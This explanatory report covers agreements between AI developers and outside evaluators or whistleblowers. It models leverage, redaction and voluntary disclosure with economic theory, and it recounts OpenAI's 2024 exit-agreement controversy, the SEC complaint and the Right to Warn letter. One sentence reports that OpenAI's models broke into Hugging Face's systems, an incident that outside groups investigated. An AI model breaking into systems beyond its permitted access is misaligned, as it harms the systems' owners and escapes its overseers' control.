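# Agreements between AI developers and outside auditors or whistleblowers over safety disclosure

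## What is bargained over, and how control of the stakes shapes the result

Companies that build advanced AI models hold most of the evidence about how safe those models are, including internal test results, logs of the models' behavior in use, and unreleased versions. They also employ the people who know the models' weak points. An outsider who wants to check a company's safety claims usually needs the company's agreement first, and a worker who leaves usually remains bound by a confidentiality agreement. The parties bargain over the terms of these agreements as they would over any other contract, and those terms determine much of what governments, customers and the public can learn about AI safety.

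In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed giving external, independent auditors privileged and secure access to private information so that they could check developers' claims. They left open who would pay for the audits. They accepted that companies have good reasons to guard trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, but argued that these reasons become a problem when they turn into an incentive to evade scrutiny.

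AI companies now let outside evaluators in, but mostly on the companies' own terms. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. They say independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of firms. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access. This commitment widens what evaluators may see, but each company still decides whether to honor it.

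### The parties and what they trade

A developer is a company that builds advanced AI models and holds the evidence about their safety. An evaluator is an outside body that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. An auditor is an evaluator that checks those models or claims against a standard. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports a danger or a breach of law to an authority or the public.

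Evaluators most want access, which ranges from shallow to deep. At the shallow end, an evaluator sends prompts to a model through the same kind of interface that customers use. At the deep end, it sees the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and internal activity, or works in the developer's offices and questions staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers still decide how much access to give, and that the access they give is often shallow. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) similarly finds that evaluators typically get limited access to the model, limited technical information and limited time.

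Scope is the set of questions, dates, models and records that an agreement lets an evaluator examine. It matters separately from access because an evaluator can have deep access to the wrong system. Evaluators can also ask for more time. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch, which leaves little room to rerun a test that gave an odd result. When METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, investigated how OpenAI's models came to break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to more visits, which extended the work from two planned days to six.

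The parties also bargain over redaction, the removal of non-public information from a report at the developer's request. A redaction statement is an evaluator's published statement on whether redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes limits on redaction proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Such a clause is hard to apply because "commercially sensitive" and "unfavorable" overlap a good deal.

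Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of publication: no public information, a statement only that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with the evidence. They also describe an exit clause under which the developer may block publication of the findings, but the purpose and dates of the review still become public.

Kalkar and colleagues distinguish evaluations that a developer permits from those it commissions and pays for, though the developer controls the terms of both. Permission alone gives evaluators little incentive to do the work and may still come with limits on reporting, while payment creates a conflict of interest.

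Some legal terms restrict what auditors and whistleblowers can say, and others protect them. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids sharing specified information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the other party, even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans and legal action. Charnock and colleagues want the agreement itself to include a safe harbor for tests within the agreed scope and reports through the agreed channel. They also want the agreement to preserve any whistleblowing rights the evaluator's staff already have.

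The developer mainly gains public credibility from these agreements. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, lists the benefits of outside assessment as confidence in safety claims, independence of method and additional expertise. Independence is the evaluator's main asset in the bargain, because a developer can hire experts but cannot supply independence itself.

Evaluators also have secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe four sets: what each side wants to keep private, and what each side needs from the other. Conflict arises where one side's private set overlaps with the other's needs. A developer wants to protect its weights, its training methods and the details of its safeguards. An evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, and some way to confirm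 that the model it tested is the one customers will get. The evaluator also wants to hide its test questions, since a developer that logs them could train the next model on the answers. Bucknall and colleagues complain that most of the literature focuses on the developer's privacy and overlooks the evaluator's.

A departing worker makes a simpler trade with the developer, typically agreeing to stay silent in return for money or shares. Here too, one side may control something the other believes it already owns. OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, put former employees' vested equity at risk.

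### Leverage and the outside option

Some evaluators get weeks inside a company and freedom over what they write, while others get a few days with an interface. Trust and skill explain part of the difference, but much of it comes from what each side could do without the other. A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement. Leverage is the ability to obtain better terms, and it grows as a party's own outside option improves and shrinks as the other side's improves.

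The usual way to make this precise comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which asks what two rational people should each expect from a chance to cooperate. Nash assumed that they never settle on a deal if another would leave both better off, that removing options they would not have chosen does not change the outcome, and that two people in symmetrical positions gain equally. From these conditions, he derived that the parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, with each gain measured from what that party would have had with no deal. If they can compensate each other with money, this amounts to splitting the gains from cooperation evenly.

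Suppose an agreement is worth 10 in total. Without it, the developer still gets 6, because it can release its model, publish its own safety report and lose only some credibility. The evaluator gets 0, because it has nothing to evaluate. Cooperation adds 4, which the two sides divide equally, so the developer ends with 8 and the evaluator with 2. This split maximizes the product of their gains, at 2 × 2 = 4. A split of 7 and 3, for instance, gives 1 × 3 = 3.

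If a law forbids the developer to release the model without an evaluation, the developer's outside option falls to 0. Cooperation then adds the full 10, and each party receives 5. The evaluator's share rises from 2 to 5, although its skill and arguments have not changed. In general, if the outside options are D for the developer and E for the evaluator, and D + E is less than 10, the developer receives (10 + D − E)/2, so each point added to a party's outside option raises its share by half a point.

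The shares stand for terms rather than money, such as a wider scope, a narrower right to redact, or another two weeks. Most of these agreements are closer to barter than to a sale, and in barter the gains need not be equal. Nash gives an example in which two people swap small goods such as a book, a bat, a pen and a knife, and the best bargain leaves one 12 units better off and the other 5. So the arithmetic is a good guide to the direction in which a law or a rival pushes the terms, but not to how far they move.

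Two American state laws of 2026, as described by Kalkar and colleagues, show the difference. California's SB 813 creates a designation for independent verification organizations, which are licensed bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. It does not require developers to use them, so it may raise evaluators' standing but does little to change the developer's outside option. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year from 2028. A developer that goes without an audit will then be breaking the law, which is much closer to the second half of the example.

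Although the Illinois statute requires the developer to retain an auditor, the developer does not need any particular one. If a second evaluator would do the same job for a share of 2, the developer's fallback in its talks with the first evaluator is 8 instead of 0, and the first evaluator's share drops from 5 to 1. With more rivals, it drops further. Developers that can choose freely among evaluators therefore regain much of the leverage they lose under the mandate.

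Nash's model also assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so walking away leaves both where they started. This assumption fits the field badly because a developer can often close accounts, decline the next project, cancel shares or sue. This is unilateral control over stakes, one party's power to decide alone what the other gains or loses.

In the voluntary case, the outside options were 6 for the developer and 0 for the evaluator. If the developer can impose a loss of 4 on an evaluator that refuses its terms, without losing anything itself, the outside options become 6 and −4. The developer might have this power because the evaluator's other research runs on the same accounts. Cooperation now adds 8 relative to the outside options, and each side takes 4 of it, so the developer ends with 10 and the evaluator with 0. The evaluator gains nothing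 from the agreement, but it is right to sign because refusing would leave it with −4. This assumes that the evaluator believes the threat and that the developer would rather carry it out than let the matter go.

Access that a company can take back is common in AI research. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines who controls the computing power and models behind evaluation projects, including ten in Africa that ran their own evaluations. A team that controls the design and publication of its work still gets only a "partial" grade if it depends on infrastructure that a provider can withdraw. That seems right, because the possibility of withdrawal can affect what the team is willing to write even if the provider has never withdrawn anything.

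### When silence gives a developer away, and when it does not

So far, the evaluator has needed good terms to make unfavorable findings public. A well-known economic argument suggests the terms might hardly matter, because a developer would end up publishing such findings voluntarily.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a seller of apples. A box holds anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, buyers know that the seller knows, and the seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie. If an unlabeled box held three apples, the seller could have written "at least three" and charged more. The same is true of any other number above zero, so buyers conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. By the same reasoning, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller can foresee this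 and does best by stating the true number.

Lecture notes by Jiang (2023), in *Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, show the steps on a scale from 0 to 1. If every seller were silent, buyers would assume the average, 1/2, so sellers above 1/2 would disclose. With only the lower half silent, buyers would lower their estimate of a silent seller to 1/4. Sellers above 1/4 would then disclose, and the estimate would fall to 1/8. This continues until only the worst seller stays silent, and that seller gains nothing by it.

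Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version. An interested party holds several pieces of data and may report or conceal any of them, but may not misreport. Milgrom had in mind salesmen and buyers, and regulated firms and their regulators. If the buyer responds sensibly to every report, the only stable outcome is for the buyer to adopt "extreme skepticism" about anything missing and for the seller to conceal nothing relevant. If AI developers and the public are in the same position as the seller and buyer, voluntary disclosure would seem to be enough.

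The result depends on some strong conditions. The strongest, as Milgrom acknowledges, is that the buyer can verify statements like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that others study what happens without that assumption. He did show that when the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the seller reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer's skepticism no longer forces the seller to disclose the rest. A developer that condenses forty test results into a one-page summary is in roughly the same position as that seller.

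Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined this puzzle for company managers, who often withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without harming the business. Despite the argument above, they can do this successfully if investors are unsure whether a forecast exists. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea. A manager who knows nothing has to stay silent and one with bad news chooses to, but investors cannot tell which is which. They give both the benefit of the doubt, and the manager with bad news gains from it.

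For AI, the two cases are that the developer has no finding or that it has one and withholds it. Let a finding exist with probability p. If it exists, its value x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best). The developer sees the finding and decides whether to publish it. The developer cannot falsify the finding, and wants the public's estimate of its safety to be as high as possible.

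Publishing gives an estimate of x. Silence gives some fixed estimate, the same whatever the developer is hiding. So the developer publishes when x is above that estimate and withholds when x is below it, and the threshold t equals the estimate itself. What should the public believe, then, on hearing nothing? Silence arises in two ways:

- No finding exists. This has probability 1 − p, and the best guess about safety is the plain average, 1/2.
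- A finding exists but lies below t. This has probability p × t, and the average of such findings is t/2.

Weighting the two guesses by their probabilities and setting the result equal to t gives

t = [(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

Multiplying out and collecting terms leaves p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive root of this equation is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The developer withholds every finding below t. The same equation gives the probability that the public hears nothing, √(1 − p), and the share of those cases in which the developer is withholding a finding, 1 − √(1 − p).

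| Chance that a finding exists (p) | Developer withholds findings below (t) | Chance of silence | Share of silences that hide a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% | none |

At p = 0.75, the worst third of findings is never disclosed. At p = 0.99, only about the worst eleventh is withheld, and at p = 1 everything is disclosed, as in Grossman's apple box example. Disclosure increases as the public becomes more confident that a finding exists, even if it learns nothing about the finding's content.

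This is why it helps to announce that an evaluation took place. An announcement with the evaluator's name and the dates contains no result, no trade secret and nothing an attacker could use. But if it moves the public's p from 0.75 to 0.99, a developer that cares about its reputation will publish findings between 0.09 and 0.33 that it would otherwise have withheld. On this reasoning, the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe is not as weak as it looks, because the developer can block the findings but cannot pretend there were none. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that Google DeepMind often refers to third-party assessment without naming the third parties. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which evaluations have findings that are still unpublished.

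The announcement has to come before anyone knows the result. If the developer can decide afterwards whether to mention the evaluation, it can withhold that fact as well as the result, and the original uncertainty returns. Choosing when to commission a review has a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to invite evaluators when they expect good findings.

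An evaluation can also end without a finding. If evaluators had five days and a slow interface, their silence may plausibly mean that they could not reach a conclusion, which lowers p and raises t. Tight deadlines can therefore protect a developer even if nobody set them for that purpose. Kalkar and colleagues propose making "insufficient evidence" a reportable result, so that a developer could not game an assessment by withholding information.

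Real readers may not reason like the ones in the model. Charnock and colleagues fear that people will instead hear that a review happened, assume the developer passed, and feel safer than they should, in which case the announcement does harm. An investor's analyst or a specialist journalist may well ask where the results are, but someone who glances at a headline probably will not. The benefit depends on whether the skeptical readers are the ones whose opinions matter to the developer.

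Jiang's notes include a proof that if the public starts with a more favorable view of what findings are likely to contain, the threshold for disclosure rises and developers disclose less. The public interprets a trusted developer's silence more generously, so that developer has more to gain from staying silent.

Developers may also have an innocent reason to withhold findings, since publishing can itself harm them. Jiang sets out a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, in which the manager always has information but loses an amount c by releasing it, for example because competitors learn something. On the scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, the developer then withholds everything below 2c, even when the public knows that a finding exists. With c = 0.1, the worst fifth stays hidden. So announcing evaluations will not bring out every finding as long as disclosure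 gives away real secrets. Narrow redaction lowers c and can therefore increase what the public learns, since a developer that can strike out two sensitive paragraphs has less reason to suppress the whole report.

This is also why redaction statements deserve close attention, even though they are short. A redaction hides information just as silence does, and a reader cannot tell from a clean page whether anything was removed. An evaluator's statement that the developer removed nothing important comes close to providing the check that Milgrom's result requires. Whether readers should believe the statement depends on what the evaluator stood to lose by reporting that something important was removed.

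### Contesting a redaction

A developer may want a passage removed from an evaluator's draft when the evaluator thinks the passage matters and the stated reason for removing it is weak. The evaluator can accept the redaction, or contest it by refusing the change or by disclosing publicly that something material is missing.

Let b be the benefit of contesting, which covers the public value of the passage and the evaluator's reputation for not backing down. Let V be the value of future access to the developer's models and staff, and r the chance that the evaluator loses that access by contesting. The evaluator contests only if the benefit exceeds the expected loss, or b > rV.

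With b = 3 and V = 20, an evaluator that puts the risk at r = 0.1 expects to lose 2, which is less than b, so it contests. At r = 0.2 it expects to lose 4 and gives way, even though the passage is just as important and the evaluator just as honest. The evaluator's choice changes at r = b/V = 0.15.

In a voluntary arrangement the developer sets r, which makes this different from an ordinary business risk that neither party controls. A developer that wants the passage removed needs only to give the evaluator the impression that r is somewhat above 0.15, for example by mentioning "reviewing the partnership" or by being slow to confirm the next project. Because the evaluator gives way, the developer never has to follow through, and it gives up nothing by applying pressure. Anyone who later inspects the record will find no contested redactions and no evaluator that lost its access, just as they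 would if the two had got along perfectly.

The developer can also set r according to how much it wants to hide. At r = 0.2, the evaluator accepts every redaction worth less than 4 to contest. This threshold rises to 10 at r = 0.5 and to 20 at r = 1, where the evaluator contests a redaction only if that single passage is worth more than its entire future with the developer. If a contract fixed r at 0.1, the evaluator would contest any redaction worth more than 2. Charnock and colleagues make the related point that agreeing on access rights in advance reduces the risk that a developer will restrict access during a review. They also say that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work.

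Legal exposure also raises the evaluator's expected loss from contesting. If there is a 5 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost the evaluator 30, the expected loss rises by 1.5. At r = 0.1 the total is now 3.5, which exceeds 3, so an evaluator that would have contested gives way. A safe harbor removes the 1.5 and restores the original decision. This effect is a better argument for safe harbors than the number of lawsuits, which may well be zero because evaluators give way before they are sued.

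V matters as much as r, and generous access raises V. An evaluator with a desk in the developer's building, a company laptop and a continuing arrangement sees far more than one with a test account, but also has far more to lose. If V rises from 20 to 60, the risk at which the evaluator gives up a passage worth 3 falls from 0.15 to 0.05. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, and for detecting problems they are probably right. But deeper access makes it more important that someone other than the developer decides when it ends.

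### What the models leave out

All of these models assume that the parties meet once, but real evaluators and developers deal with each other repeatedly, which particularly affects the redaction contest. After a contest the passage is already public, so cutting off the evaluator can't make it secret again and may look vindictive. In a single encounter, a sensible developer might let the matter go, and a sensible evaluator would know this and ignore the threat of being cut off. The threat becomes believable when there will be later reports and other evaluators are watching, because the developer might want to make an example of this one. Repetition can also discipline the developer, because dropping an evaluator after a critical report gives readers reason to doubt favorable reports from those that remain.

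That second effect is the evaluator's main advantage. The developer hires the evaluator to gain credibility, and the more control it keeps over r, the less credibility it gains. A developer confident in its safety record therefore has good reason to give up that control by contract before the work starts, while one with something to hide would rather keep it. The formulas above leave this effect out, and its strength in practice again depends on whether readers notice who had the power to end the arrangement.

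Repeated news also complicates the disclosure models. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that models in Dye's tradition are static and involve one piece of information. A manager who expects more news later has to consider how today's disclosure will look beside tomorrow's. AI developers face the same problem because they release new models every few months and receive a stream of findings. Grossman deliberately left out long-term relationships to give sellers the strongest possible motive to hide information.

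The timing of a disclosure sometimes reveals that a company had been withholding information. Jung and Kwon observe that if investors learn bad news from elsewhere, and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared, the managers must have had that information already. The same inference would apply to a developer that responds to a public incident by releasing a reassuring internal assessment dated three months earlier.

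The models also leave out whistleblowers. Suppose p is still 0.75, but half of all withheld findings leak before the public makes up its mind, with no extra penalty for having concealed them. Silence is now more reassuring when nothing has leaked, so the developer tries to hide more, and the threshold rises from 1/3 to about 0.39. But because half of the withheld findings get out, the share of all findings that stays hidden falls from a third to about a fifth. If the developer is also penalized when concealment comes to light, it has a reason to hide less.

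Nash also assumed that the bargainers were equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Those assumptions do not fit a small nonprofit negotiating with the legal department of a very large company. The nonprofit also has to bargain over evidence it has not seen, so it can hardly know what to give up in exchange for a log file.

The formulas leave out honest disagreement about danger, which is their most worrying omission for a reader of real cases. In them, a redaction is an attempt to conceal something, and an evaluator that gives way has yielded to pressure. But a developer may sincerely believe that a passage would help someone break into its systems, and the evaluator may come to agree after an explanation that neither can publish. In that case b was never 3 and may have been negative, and dropping the passage was the right decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether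 the evaluator was persuaded or pressured unless the two sides keep a record of what the developer asked to remove and why.

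## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract that barred them from ever criticizing the company. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. The contract also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a quiet former employee had no complaints or was barred from voicing them. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by the news site Vox on May 17, 2024, broke the story. Documents leaked afterward show in unusual detail how a developer can use its control over former employees' shares to keep them silent.

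### What departing staff had to sign

Employees of technology startups take much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, as they complete set periods of work. OpenAI's exit paperwork put vested shares at risk, though employees usually assume that a company can no more take them back than last year's salary. A second Vox article, on May 22, quoted a separation letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims "in order to retain" their vested units, OpenAI's term for its shares. The release came with the non-disparagement clause and a broad non-disclosure agreement.

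A contract normally requires each side to give something. Companies that want a departing employee to stay silent usually offer extra severance pay, but OpenAI offered only the shares the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Suppose a departing employee has vested shares worth 100, and an ordinary employer offers severance of 10 for signing an exit agreement. Someone who refuses keeps the 100, so only people who value their freedom to speak at less than 10 will sign. Under OpenAI's terms, someone who believed the threat to their shares would sign unless they valued that freedom at more than 100, and the company paid nothing for the signature. In the bargaining model, the threat lowered the employee's outside option.

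The company also gave people little time to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week, a representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received a reminder that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. One who declined and went to a lawyer received new documents that no longer mentioned cancelling vested equity, but said that anyone who did not sign would be unable to take part in future share sales.

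Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, describes a bargain closer to the ordinary kind, in which the company offers something the employee does not yet own. According to a summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, by the AI commentator Zvi, OpenAI dismissed him just before his first shares vested and offered him the shares, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit documents. He refused. This differs less than it seems from threatening vested equity, because an employer that chooses the dismissal date can decide whether the shares have vested by then.

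### How vested shares can lose their value

Shareholders in a listed company can sell on any trading day, but employees of a private company generally have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell their shares to approved buyers. Shares that their owner can never sell may be worth very little, even if nobody cancels them.

Vox found clauses on cancellation and share sales in the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. CNBC, as quoted by Zvi, found another clause on forced sales. OpenAI had the power to decide under all of these clauses.

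| How shares could lose value | What the documents provided | What OpenAI said in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for not signing | Vested shares disappear if a leaver does not sign a general release within 60 days | It had never canceled vested shares and never would |
| Cancellation after dismissal | The company may reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero | The same general promise |
| Exclusion from share sales | The company alone decides who may take part | Former employees had been able to sell at the same price as others, and it did not expect that to change |
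| Forced sale | The company may buy back shares at any time for their "fair market value" | It had never required a repurchase at $0 |

OpenAI's answer about share sales did not include the limits on how much people could sell. CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of shares, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

Former employees worried about a forced sale at $0 because, they said, they had to report a fair market value of zero on a US tax form whenever they received shares. They asked OpenAI whether it could buy them out at that price. It replied that it had never done so, but did not promise in that reply that it never would.

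It is harder to establish who at OpenAI chose these terms. Chief executive Sam Altman apologized on May 18 and said he had not known about the cancellation provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox found Altman's signature on the incorporation documents, dated April 10, 2023. Kwon and the head of personnel, Diane Yoon, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day demand, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not answer directly when Vox asked how the clauses got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge.

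An executive can sign a long corporate document without reading every clause, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew. Kwon's position is more difficult because the separation letter stated the demand plainly. Nobody has established who approved the later threat to exclude a former employee from share sales.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build advanced AI responsibly. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticize it mattered more than his shares. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, he says that he told OpenAI he could not sign the exit agreement because he considered the policy unethical, and that the company accepted his decision.

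On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, a user called simeon_c suggested that funders reward Kokotajlo for refusing, and another user asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo estimated it at 85 percent or more of his family's net worth, and confirmed when asked that this meant losing about $85 for every $15 the family kept. News outlets later put the sum at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers.

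Refusing to sign the exit agreement put Kokotajlo's vested equity at risk, yet it gave him only part of the freedom he wanted. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still applied after he left, so he could say that OpenAI was acting irresponsibly but could not freely support the charge with what he had seen inside. His refusal did let him disclose the exit agreement itself. People who had signed could not mention it, so the public was likely to learn of it only from someone who had refused or from a leak.

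OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's first article, according to AIWI. A spokesperson told Piper that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told her that this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The claim about the past may well be true, since none of the reporting identifies an actual cancellation. But it is poor evidence of how much pressure people were under, because most of them signed and OpenAI had no occasion to carry out the threat. Kokotajlo could have been the exception, but he resigned in April, so his 60 days had apparently not run out by May 17, and OpenAI reversed course before it had to decide what to do about him. His lawyer, the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig, later wrote that the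 company had restored Kokotajlo's equity.

### What the release covered

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Piper later said this exception covered the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI.

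The individual emails differed in ways that mattered to people deciding whether to speak. Some said that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received an actual release, but only from the non-disparagement clause and a ban on recruiting colleagues. Schlatter was still bound by the promise not to reveal the non-disparagement clause. Announcing the release would have broken that promise, so Schlatter wrote back to ask for permission, and received it.

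Piper knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received a release email, except people with mutual clauses. People who left earlier could get a release by asking. AIWI counts only five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. The gap is weak evidence that restrictions continue, since most people who are released have no reason to announce it.

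Two limits remained. OpenAI did not release anyone from ordinary confidentiality, and it did not promise to admit everyone to future share sales.

An exit agreement can bind an outside evaluator. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, signed the release on leaving OpenAI and later sold the shares to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. OpenAI emailed to say that it would release Barnes from the non-disparagement clause, but the email's legal effect was unclear because the original agreement required both parties to sign any change.

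Barnes also doubted that the clause was the main restraint, and said that fear of losing money had never affected any decision. Barnes thought confidentiality agreements mattered more, along with informal pressures, such as the risk that a company would be less keen on joint research or treat a critic's former colleagues worse. Barnes added that many researchers want to remain neutral experts rather than become campaigners. If Barnes is right, removing the non-disparagement clause frees former staff to comment on public information, but most of what they know remains confidential.

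### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers took the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Their lawyers followed the formal complaint with a letter to its chair dated July 1, 2024. The letter, as summarized in Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), alleged four violations:

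- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

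The lawyers relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A threat can therefore breach the rule even if the company never acts on it, so OpenAI's assurance that it had never canceled any shares would not be a complete answer. The rule also covers private companies, as OpenAI was. It is less useful for AI safety because it protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. A worker who believes that a model is dangerous, but has no evidence that the company misled investors, may have nothing to report to the SEC, and the rule does not protect a conversation with a journalist.

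By July OpenAI had withdrawn the non-disparagement clause, but the lawyers argued that the SEC should still act. They cited the SEC's 2015 case against the contractor KBR, which the SEC sanctioned even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact people who had signed. They asked for fines regardless of any later corrections, and for notices telling all current and former staff that the improper terms were void.

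Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office gave the letter to the press, said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers. OpenAI and the SEC did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Five senators then wrote to Altman, asking him to confirm that the company had removed any terms that could penalize employees for raising concerns, and Grassley asked for details of any SEC investigation. AIWI reports that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any action. The SEC may have closed the matter, settled on an informal correction or never opened an investigation.

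### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower protections offered little help, because they focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

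The signatories made four demands. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or use vested shares to punish critics. They should give staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. Companies should support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

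The fourth demand caused most of the argument. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that disclosing confidential information from a leading AI company could itself be dangerous, and that the letter would let safety staff decide when to do so. Achiam also feared that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Company leaders had long tolerated public warnings about AI, and in return, on Achiam's account, staff followed a firm rule against disclosing confidential information. Achiam would have accepted a narrower right to discuss risks without disclosing that information.

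Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered the point about meetings from experience. Colleagues had invited Askell to launch discussions, even though they knew an ethical objection could delay the launch, because they trusted Askell to be reasonable. But Askell's case differs from Achiam's, because an objection raised in a meeting does not expose the company's secrets.

The exchange was partly about the meaning of "confidential". In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets and other intellectual property from confidential information. Trade secrets and other intellectual property explain how a system works and would help a competitor copy it. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. For instance, an employee who revealed that managers had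 skipped a promised safety test would tell competitors almost nothing about how to build the model.

That distinction answers some of Achiam's objection, but the letter does not apply it consistently. Its third demand explicitly protects trade secrets, while the fourth asks only that people avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily". The signatories also did not specify who decides whether an internal process has failed. An employee might honestly believe that managers had ignored a concern when they had examined it and disagreed. Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, defended the fourth demand as a way to make companies build a process that works. Companies would have a reason to build one because staff could go to the public until they did.

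Jacob Hilton, who also signed, stressed that the public had no good way to check whether companies kept their voluntary safety promises. An employee who saw a company break one might have nobody to tell except the company. Zvi supported the first three demands but thought the fourth went too far, partly because he did not believe any company would keep a promise never to retaliate. He distinguished dismissal, which may sometimes be a fair response to a leak, from lawsuits or the loss of shares. This seems a workable compromise, because a company needs to be able to keep secrets from someone it no longer trusts but can do so without taking that person's past earnings.

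OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also mentioned an anonymous hotline for staff and a new safety committee. The hotline met part of the second demand, but the signatories had also wanted a way to report concerns to regulators and an independent body.

### Which companies have published their policies

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and recognizes that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC. As of January 2026, AIWI found that OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. But AIWI also found that the protection against retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that the people who handle complaints may not be independent enough of the company's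 lawyers, HR department and executives.

At that point, Anthropic had described parts of its policy and committed to publishing it. Its severance agreements had also once contained non-disparagement terms. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing these terms since June 1, would not enforce existing ones, and would let people who had signed them say so.

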